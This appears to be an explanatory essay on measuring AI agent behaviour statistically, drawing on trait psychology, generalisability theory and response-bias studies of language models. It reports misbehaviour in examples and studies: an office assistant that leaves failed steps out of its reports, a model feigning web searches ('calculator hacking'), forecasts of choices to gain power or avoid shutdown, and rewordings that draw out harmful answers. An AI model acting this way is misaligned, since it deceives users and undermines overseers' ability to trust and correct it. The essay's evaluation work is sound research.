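Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the problem by drawing their test cases from real use. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They measure how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur and compare the rates with those in real conversations after the model's release. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method also worked, though less well, with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions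 from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data.

Sampling conversations at random did not prevent every large prediction error. One behaviour the researchers tried to predict for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, and a larger sample would not have removed those errors.

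### How people weigh new cases and repeated ones

People seem to grasp part of this without any statistics. In *Adding types, but not tokens, affects property induction*, Xie, Navarro and Hayes (2020) asked 848 adults to imagine studying the wildlife of an unexplored island. They saw one to four pictures of green parrots that had "gabbro bones", each with an identity code showing whether the parrot was new or one they had already seen. They then rated how likely various other birds were to have gabbro bones.

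Seeing more parrots made participants more confident about very similar birds and less confident about dissimilar ones. If all birds had gabbro bones, a growing sample would be unlikely to contain only green parrots. Seeing the same parrot again had little effect, except when every picture showed a single parrot. In that case repeats lowered the ratings, but a second experiment with 545 people found no clear sign of this.

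In a third experiment, everyone saw the same picture several times, and only the codes and the background story differed. Ratings generally fell as the number of pictures rose if participants believed that each picture showed a different parrot, but not if they believed that all of them showed the same one. The evidence for this contrast was only moderate. A fourth experiment tested whether people had ignored the repeats. Those who had seen one parrot four times later recognised it more accurately than those who had seen it once, so people had remembered the repeats even though they gave them little weight.

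Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) found in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that people's generalisations also depend on how they think the examples were chosen. If a guide points out only birds with gabbro bones, and all of them are parrots, the absence of owls suggests that owls lack such bones. But if the guide points out whichever bird comes along, the absence of owls suggests only that owls are scarce. Similarly, if every complaint about the office assistant concerns a long job, the fault may occur only in long jobs, or users may check the reports on those jobs more carefully.

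### When repeats are still needed

The participants were right to discount repeats, because a parrot that has gabbro bones one day still has them the next. But an agent may behave differently on two occasions that are alike in every way the tester can describe. The office assistant left out the failure in 12 of 20 runs in circumstance 10. A single run would have shown either an omission or a full report, but not that both were common.

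*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency in 12 AI systems that handle telephone calls, such as calls to rebook a flight, by putting each system through the same scenarios several times. For the median system, the share of scenarios handled accurately at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share handled accurately every time. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated caller, which was also an AI system, though automatic checks discarded conversations in which the caller strayed from its instructions.

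Any claim about a particular circumstance therefore requires repeated runs. Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate, since 12 omissions in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Repeats are also needed to find out how omissions are distributed. One run in each of 200 circumstances cannot show whether a program omits a tenth of failures in every circumstance or all failures in a tenth of circumstances. Two runs in each of 100 circumstances can, because in the second case omissions would always come in pairs.

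Starting each run with an empty context keeps a language model's earlier answers from affecting later ones. Whether the repeats then differ depends largely on the sampling temperature. A model writes an answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and chooses each token at random from a weighted list. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely one, so 20 repeats of one prompt produce nearly the same answer and provide little more information than one run. Messing cites a study in which quirks of the computing equipment made accuracy scores vary even at this setting, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

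*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. If users will run the model at a higher temperature, a test at zero hides behaviour they will encounter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

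They also had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Thousands of repeats of one exact prompt may thus give a very precise estimate for that prompt that is misleading about the request in general. The office assistant's testers should likewise vary the files, names and phrasings across their 20 runs of a circumstance, except where these are part of how they have defined it.

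### Behaviour too rare to appear in the test

Some behaviour matters even if it happens once in a million runs. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out that rate by direct testing with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million runs in which the behaviour never occurred. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled replies for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. Under those assumptions, they had a 95 per cent chance of catching every new kind with a rate above about 0.003 per cent, which is about 20 expected occurrences in the sample. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

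Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test is too short to contain. A single answer only shows whether the model misbehaved. But each prompt also has an elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model would misbehave in response to it, and this can be measurable even if the model has never done so. Among more prompts, the highest *p* will tend to be higher. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern, which they use as follows:

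1. Estimate *p* for each prompt in the test, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and note what fraction of prompts score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
4. Extend the line to the fraction that matters in use, such as one prompt in 100,000.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a *p* of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. This forecast is possible even if the test produced no failures.

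Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

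They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under thousands of different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when developers would most need a forecast.

The method depends on the test prompts coming from the same mix as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their samples. For most of their misuse tests, they also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because measuring the latter takes many samples. Angell and colleagues measure it using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal states to make a less safe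 version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered version was. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

Angell and colleagues then used such estimates from 30 per cent of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which made the task easier than forecasting responses to new requests.

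Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report a much less encouraging test. They took real WildChat user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They point out that such a forecast can fail because the line bends beyond the range of the test, or because the later prompts include a rare and dangerous kind that the test happened to miss. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The scores of the common prompts may not help to predict how the model will respond to the rare ones.

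In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts that produce behaviour at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

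These forecasts can give an early warning that a model is closer to failure than its clean record suggests. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the test may have lacked the dangerous kind of prompt.

### When to stop

Testers who keep going until the results look good will usually get good-looking results in the end. They should therefore choose the stopping point before the main test, from the precision that the claim needs:

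1. Write down the mix of circumstances that the claim covers and the largest acceptable standard error.
2. Run a small pilot, with at least two runs in each circumstance, to estimate *B* and *W*.
3. Choose the number of runs per circumstance. If setting up a new circumstance costs as much as *c* runs, the most economical number is about √(*cW*/*B*).
4. Use the variance formula to find how many circumstances are needed, then run them all and stop.

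Suppose the testers treat their 200 runs as a pilot and want a standard error of 3 points for office work in general. If adding a circumstance uses as much of the budget as ten runs, they should run each circumstance about four times. They then need 57 circumstances, or 228 runs, to reach that standard error.

A pilot of ten circumstances is an unreliable basis for this plan. If the testers had left out circumstance 10, they would have estimated *B* at 0.008 instead of 0.037 and planned for only 19 circumstances. They should recalculate *B* when they reach the planned number and continue testing if it is larger than expected. They should not stop early if *B* looks smaller, since a run of easy circumstances would make both the rate and its spread look low.

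A claim that the rate is below some limit needs a different stopping point. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant leaves out fewer than 5 per cent of failures in the target mix, the testers need 59 clean runs, each in a newly drawn circumstance. If one run contains an omission, they have not established the claim. One omission in 93 runs would have been acceptable if they had planned 93 from the start, but extending the test after seeing the omission gives the assistant a second chance to pass. Testers who want the option to extend must include it in the original plan and require more runs at both stages.

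## Judging whether a trait word is warranted

Test results can show how often an agent misbehaves in a stated mix of circumstances. People who rely on those results usually want a simpler word, such as honest, cautious or reliable. These words name traits, which are dispositions assumed to hold across many circumstances. Anyone who uses one without qualification is therefore also predicting behaviour in untested circumstances.

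"She is honest" can be a comparison, meaning that she is more honest than most people and would still be so in other circumstances, or a statement about level, meaning that she rarely deceives anyone, whatever the circumstances. If everybody in an office hands in every wallet they find, they are all honest about wallets in the second sense, but none of them is more honest than the others. Psychologists have mostly studied comparisons, and their main tool for this applies equally well to AI systems.

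### Dividing a score into its parts

Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalisability theory in 1963 as a way to work out how much scores would change if the test conditions did. In its simplest form, the theory treats every score as a sum:

score = overall average + agent + circumstance + interaction + residual.

The agent term is the difference between this agent's average and the overall average. The circumstance term is how much this circumstance raises or lowers scores in general. The interaction is whatever this agent regularly does in this circumstance beyond those two effects, and the residual is the variation from one run to the next. More complicated tests need more terms. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) describes an essay examination in which the writers, prompts and raters all vary, which gives seven effects instead of three.

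Suppose the office assistant's testers try a second rival in circumstances 7 to 10, and its record there is the reverse of the assistant's. These are the percentages of failed steps that each program leaves out:

| | Circumstance 7 | Circumstance 8 | Circumstance 9 | Circumstance 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 5 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| Second rival | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
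| Both programs | 32.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 25 |

If these are the true rates, there is no residual. The assistant's 60 per cent in circumstance 10 is the overall average of 25, plus 0 for the agent, 7.5 for the circumstance and 27.5 for the interaction. Over all eight cells, the interaction accounts for 89 per cent of the variation, the circumstances for 11 per cent and the agents for none. Neither program is more honest overall, but a user who knows which job is coming next can easily choose the better one.

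The generalisability coefficient is the share of variation in measured scores, from 0 to 1, that would persist if the tester drew new test conditions. Let *A*, *I* and *R* be the variances of the agent, interaction and residual terms. If each agent has *n* runs in each of *k* circumstances,

coefficient = *A* / (*A* + *I*/*k* + *R*/(*kn*)).

Here *A* is zero, so the coefficient is zero however many runs the testers add. The formula omits circumstance effects because a hard circumstance shared by all agents makes them look worse without changing their order. A second coefficient, for scores that people will read as levels rather than rankings, adds those effects to the error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies both coefficients to depression scores that language models gave patients.

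Both coefficients measure how well a test distinguishes between agents, so neither helps in the office where everyone hands in wallets. To call those people honest, an observer needs evidence that they keep almost nothing that isn't theirs in each circumstance the word covers.

Testing several agents in the same circumstances can also help show whether circumstance 10 is hard for every program or only for the office assistant, which can't be determined from the assistant's record alone.

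Only repeated runs can separate the interaction between agent and situation from noise. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) does this with survey questions that the same people answered more than once. After subtracting the average answer to each question, it attributes 6.4 per cent of the remaining variation to the person, 54.8 per cent to stable combinations of person and question, and 38.8 per cent to noise. Most of the apparent inconsistency was therefore repeatable. The person's share would probably have been larger if all the questions had measured one trait.

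*Generalizability theory and example* describes an assessment in which several raters scored people's work on several tasks. The raters ranked people similarly, but the rankings changed considerably from task to task. More tasks would have helped, but more raters would have added little, just as more runs in the same circumstances add little to a test of the office assistant. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks that use language models as judges. If the judges differ over which system is better, asking more questions does not help. The estimate of *A* also depends on how many systems the testers compare, so comparing six gives only a rough value even if each answers thousands of questions.

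### The dispute over human consistency

When we use everyday trait words, we assume that *A* is large. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this assumption by giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in class, in games and at home. They reported in 1928 that a child who cheated in one test often passed up the chance in another, which made it hard to sort the children into honest and dishonest ones.

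Theodore Newcomb had a similar disappointment when he studied sociability. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts that he collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, such as how much each boy talked at table or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores followed a bell curve, the more outgoing of two boys in one situation would also have been more outgoing in another about 54 per cent of the time. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually turned to social psychology.

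In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies in which the correlation between a personality measure and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. He concluded that the idea of traits as broad dispositions was untenable, with the possible exception of intelligence. The book caused a crisis in the field. Many psychologists took it to mean that situations control behaviour and personality hardly matters, and the debate continued through the 1970s and early 1980s.

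Low correlations between people's behaviour in different situations do not show that situations explain the rest of the variation. In generalisability theory, a small agent share does not determine how much of the remaining variation comes from circumstances, interactions or noise. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations. These were also about 0.30 to 0.40. Mischel later complained that both sides had argued about whether the person or the situation mattered more, when they should have been studying how the two combine.

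Mischel and Philip Peake also found a possible reason why people believe so firmly in traits. They repeatedly observed how conscientious students at an American college were over a semester, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. The students varied a good deal from one type of situation to another but were fairly steady within each type. How consistent they thought they were depended on this steadiness over time and was unrelated to how much they varied between types of situation. A student who is punctual for every lecture may therefore think of himself as punctual, even if he is late for everything else.

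### What averaging restores

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that psychologists had been comparing single acts, which are as poor a guide to a person as single exam questions are to a student's knowledge. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) reports that Epstein found several kinds of response became more reliable when averaged over more occasions.

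The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of this effect. If *r* is the correlation between single situations, the average over *k* situations has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and another average over *k* new situations of the same general sort. The formula is the generalisability coefficient with one run in each circumstance. In that case the correlation *r* is *A*/(*A* + *I* + *R*), and averaging over *k* circumstances divides *I* and *R* by *k*.

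With Newcomb's 0.14 and 25 situations, the reliability is 3.5/4.36, or 0.80. With 24 situations, it would be just under 0.80.

| Situations averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with behaviour in one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Newcomb's data were better than he thought. By this formula, each boy's average over all 21 situations would have had a reliability of about 0.77, which is high enough to say that some of the boys were more outgoing than others.

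The last column shows the limits of Epstein's reply. Even someone who knew each boy's true average could predict his behaviour in the next situation with a correlation of only 0.37, the square root of 0.14. That is within the range Mischel had complained about. Of two boys, the one with the higher true average would be the more outgoing in the next situation about 62 per cent of the time. If an observer compared the two boys' averages over one set of 25 situations and then over a new set, the same boy would have the higher average in both about 80 per cent of the time.

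An average of past behaviour helps an employer who will judge a salesperson on a year of sales much more than it helps parents who want to know whether a babysitter will be patient tonight.

Diener and Larsen tested both halves of this argument outside the laboratory. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois alarm watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students recorded their feelings and what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports, or about 84 per student. The researchers then compared work with recreation, company with solitude, and new situations with familiar ones.

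Single reports were seldom highly consistent, but average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Over three weeks, the stability of average feelings was 0.79 for positive feelings and 0.81 for negative ones. Adjusting for how students used the rating scale and for their wish to look good lowered these figures only to 0.76 and 0.77. But most of the study concerned students' self-reported feelings, and Diener and Larsen point out that overt behaviour may be less consistent because different situations reward different acts.

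An average can obscure the difference between stability (sameness over time) and consistency (sameness across situations). A student's average punctuality over a year of lectures shows only how punctual that student is for lectures. To judge whether the student is punctual in general, an observer has to average over many kinds of appointment.

### Traits as distributions of behaviour

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, Fleeson proposed accepting the evidence on both sides by describing each person's trait as the whole distribution of their behaviour, including its average and spread. In three studies, people reported on their everyday behaviour for two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, ranging from very reserved to very outgoing, for example. Yet the differences between people's averages were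 almost perfectly stable, and how much each person varied was also stable.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that differences between people typically account for a share of 0.20 to 0.40 of the variation in Fleeson's work. If the correlation between single reports is the same, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging 6 to 16 reports would give a reliability of 0.80. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a similar result for Reddit posts, where about 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in 26 trait measures was within persons. That figure includes measurement noise, so people may have been more consistent than it suggests.

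*The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) combined fifteen studies of this kind to find out whether personality questionnaires predict behaviour. People's trait scores correlated with their average behaviour at 0.42 to 0.56, so the questionnaires accounted for roughly 18 to 31 per cent of the differences in people's average behaviour. This is useful, but it leaves most of those differences unexplained. *How Stable, Really?* notes that in the same studies behaviour varied more within people than between them.

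These results justify many everyday comparisons. "Ann is more outgoing than Ben" can be true and useful even if Ben is often livelier, provided the speaker means a long-run average. But averaging can hide a difference that matters. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive only towards people he has power over and the other only towards people who have power over him. A larger sample would show more precisely that their averages are equal, as it would for the office assistant and its second rival. Psychologists later found that such patterns can be stable too.

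### What the AI studies varied

Recent studies seem to give conflicting answers to the same question about language models. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had models judge one another's answers to questions from the forum AskReddit against a written account of kindness, without being told which model had written each answer. A model's "trust score" combines these judgements, giving more weight to judges that themselves scored well. To test whether models have dispositions that survive a change of instructions, Chang and colleagues gave each of five models a neutral prompt and four others that asked for a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate persona.

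The model accounted for 21 per cent of the variation among the 25 trust scores and the persona prompt for 79 per cent. Chang and colleagues took the 21 per cent as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. But the 79 per cent is all the variation among each model's own five scores, so it includes the interaction between model and persona. If all 25 scores had been random numbers, the differences between the five model averages would still have accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation. The 21 per cent is therefore strong evidence of a lasting disposition only if the personas shifted every model in much the same way, and the two percentages alone don't show whether they did.

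They got better evidence from another test, which scored five models on kindness with three sets of questions, this time without personas. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three, but Grok 4 rose from fourth place to a close second and GPT 4.1 fell from third to last. Treating the three sets as the circumstances gives a generalisability coefficient of about 0.57 for a single set and 0.80 for the average of all three. Both figures are rough because they come from only five models. Each model's score is also relative to the others, so a set of questions that made every model less kind would not have lowered the models' average score.

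*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) changed the task much more drastically. Six models steered a drone through hidden winds, assigned patients to levels of urgency and invested a portfolio, with 100 trials of each task. In every trial the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare how boldly the models acted at the same level of perceived risk. This comparison separates risk-seeking behaviour from failure to recognise risk.

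Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, is 1.00 without Grok 4 and 0.62 with it. Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the models look more consistent as a group than they were. Still, the agreement among the other five is very unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance of any five of the six models keeping the same order in all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400.

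The order also held for only one of the two characteristics that Sun and colleagues measured. The models did not keep a stable order across tasks in what the paper calls risk sensitivity, which is how strongly they changed their decisions as perceived risk rose. Even a stable order doesn't show how cautious any model is, because the most cautious of six reckless models would still be reckless. It is therefore reasonable to describe some of these models as "more cautious than the other models tested", but calling them "cautious" without qualification requires evidence about what they do when the danger is high.

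*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller role for the agent. It used situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic problem and ask for the best response. Language models, mainly the small Gemma-3-4b, played invented police officers with detailed life stories and chose among six responses, each written to express a different personality trait. The scenario explained 38.9 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the persona's average effect explained 3.8 per cent. The remaining 57.3 per cent included differences in how particular personas responded to particular scenarios. Yost and colleagues argue that this remainder was not just random noise, and repeated runs did give almost the same answers.

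The figure of 3.8 per cent may therefore greatly understate the persona's effect, which may have differed in each scenario. Repeated runs also gave nearly the same trait scores, with a reliability above 0.86. This shows that a persona would score much the same if it retook the test, but not how it would score on new scenarios.

| Study | Agents compared | What changed | What could not show up in the result | Result |
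|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, personas | 5 models | 5 persona prompts | Differences between questions, because the scores are averages over them | Model 21%, persona and interaction 79% |
| Chang and colleagues, question sets | 5 models | 3 sets of questions | Effects of persona prompts | Coefficient of about 0.57 for one set |
| Sun and colleagues | 6 models | 3 kinds of task | Effects of persona prompts | 5 models keep their order, 1 does not |
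| Yost and colleagues | Invented police officers, played mainly by one model | Scenarios | Most differences between models | Scenario 38.9%, persona 3.8%, remainder 57.3% |

The persona's shares of 79 and 3.8 per cent are compatible because the studies were designed differently. Chang and colleagues averaged over the questions before dividing up the variation, and chose personas as different as a Taoist and a company spokesperson. Yost and colleagues kept the scenarios separate, and all their personas were police officers. In either study, a researcher could raise the persona's share by choosing more extreme personas or lower it by choosing more similar ones. How consistent a trait looks in people also depends on how varied the group and the situations are. Some of the variation may also come from the test format.

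### Agents that hardly differ

An agent can be highly predictable and still get a low generalisability coefficient if the other agents behave the same way. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas and collected 20 answers from each model to each dilemma. Even where people split evenly, a single model's answers agreed with one another more than 91 per cent of the time on average. In a comparison of ten models from different families, agreement never fell below 83 per cent.

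So the results varied little from run to run, and often little between models. A ranking of these models by impulsiveness might change from one set of dilemmas to the next because the models were so close together. This would not make any of them unpredictable. A model's level of impulsiveness matters more than its rank to a user who wants to know what advice to expect.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted their advice. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Chang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they asked eight models to rate their own kindness. Grok 4 gave itself full marks but came sixth in the other models' judgement, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight and came third. Personality questionnaires predict people's average behaviour moderately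 well, but testers should not assume that these questionnaires predict a language model's behaviour equally well.

### What to call the office assistant

"Honest about failures" fairly describes what the office assistant did in the first eight of its ten circumstances. Calling it that without qualification would mislead anyone whose work often involves the other two circumstances, and calling it "dishonest" would mislead nearly everyone else.

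The first rival left out about a tenth of failures in each of the ten circumstances. Its testers could therefore state that rate without naming any circumstances, as long as they limited the claim to the range they tested, though few users would call the rival honest.

No fixed reliability coefficient determines whether a trait word is warranted. A reliability of 0.80 is a common target for comparing averages, and a company choosing between two programs for a year of mixed office work might reasonably accept it. Even a reliability of 0.99 would not justify trusting the better program with one important job, because a program with an excellent average can still fail often in the circumstances of that job.

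## Separating the agent's behaviour from the effects of the test

Someone who ticks "agree" beside every statement in a questionnaire can get the same score next month by doing so again. If all the statements describe worrying, that person will look like a steady worrier, even if they didn't read any of them. Psychologists call this tendency to answer in a certain direction, whatever the question, a response bias.

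Generalisability theory doesn't remove the problem by itself. A respondent who agrees with every item has a high average score, which the theory treats as a characteristic of the agent. A questionnaire meant to measure worry can therefore have a high generalisability coefficient without measuring worry.

Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help either. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Each model's answers changed so little between repeats that the researchers could identify the model from them. The models therefore differ in some lasting way, but the difference could be in how much they favour high numbers.

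### Reversing the questions

Many questionnaires include some statements that are scored in the opposite direction from the rest. In a test of neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, so the statement is forward-keyed, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so that statement is reverse-keyed. A worrier will agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

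Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a formula. A respondent's answer to one statement is

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many statements the noise mostly cancels out, so the average forward answer, *F*, is close to θ + *b*, and the average reverse answer, *R*, is close to 2*m* − θ + *b*. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

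θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose Clara and David answer a neuroticism test on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4.4 | 1.8 | 3 + 1.3 = 4.3 | 3.1 − 3 = 0.1 |
| David | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 |

A test with only forward-keyed statements would give Clara and David the same score. With both kinds, Clara still looks like a worrier, but David scores near the midpoint and shows a strong habit of agreeing. A test with only reverse-keyed statements would make David seem unusually calm, because his neuroticism score would be 2.0 after the tester flipped the scale.

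The same method works for tasks. If the riskier of two gambles is always option B, a model that tends to pick B whatever the gamble will seem to prefer risk. Making option A the riskier one in half of the problems lets researchers distinguish a preference for risk from a habit of picking B.

### What reversal revealed about language models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire covering five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten of the models were proprietary and the other 46 had publicly available weights. The researchers compared the results with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire.

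For each trait, they calculated the correlation ρ between respondents' forward and reverse averages. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse ones, and ρ will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward averages will also have high reverse ones, and ρ will be positive. Ignoring noise, the formula above implies that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

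Among people, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Among models, ρ ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every statement only lowers this range to roughly 78 to 87 per cent.

Bias also made some tests look much more reliable than they were. Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments, each a scale or task measuring one trait. When nearly all of an instrument's items were keyed in the same direction, models scored 0.85 to 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items agree, where 1 is perfect. Psychologists would normally take such values as evidence of a coherent trait. When instruments had equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items, agreement fell to about zero. Across the instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated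 with agreement between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the questions.

Sycophancy doesn't seem to explain the bias, because some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Larger models had only slightly less bias than smaller ones. The proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

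The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is a share of the differences between models, so it can't measure a trait that all of them have to the same degree. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, which is evidence against strong traits common to all 56. But Shao and colleagues tested nine fairly recent models and found a common pattern of high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low social dominance.

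Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too soon that language models lack dispositions. Many of the statements, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a social life, so even a model with perfectly stable dispositions might have no sensible way to answer them. The bias is also a disposition of a kind, since it was fairly stable within each model, though less so between questionnaires and tasks. Someone who relies on a model for yes-or-no answers would want to know about the bias, even if it has nothing to do with neuroticism.

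There is some evidence that models still differ after the bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete or how moral each word is. A general tendency to give high ratings shifts all of a model's answers by the same amount, so the researchers could separate it from the model's reactions to particular words. On average, these reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation in ratings. A model's peculiarities on 13 of the qualities also predicted its peculiarities on the remaining one better than other models' peculiarities did.

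Some of this may still come from how models use the scale. A model that tends to give extreme numbers will rate some words too high and others too low, and subtracting a constant doesn't correct that. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences affect what models do outside rating tasks.

### Asking for the same preference in five ways

Reversing the items exposes a preference for one end of a scale or one label, but other features of a test can also affect the answers. AI welfare researchers have disagreed about whether language models have coherent preferences, but their studies used different questions, models and methods. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the questions and models the same and varied only the method.

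The questions concerned 15 outcomes that might matter to a model, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations, and human oversight. Hung put them to eight models in five ways:

- choosing between two outcomes;
- predicting which of two outcomes it would choose;
- collecting points at a cost that rises in numbered steps, until the cost is no longer worth it;
- doing the same with the cost described in words;
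- stating how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

Each model went through each instrument five times. Hung then calculated a generalisability coefficient for the preferences that distinguish one model from another. The coefficient was 0.348 with all five instruments.

The Spearman–Brown formula, worked backwards, gives the coefficient for a single instrument:

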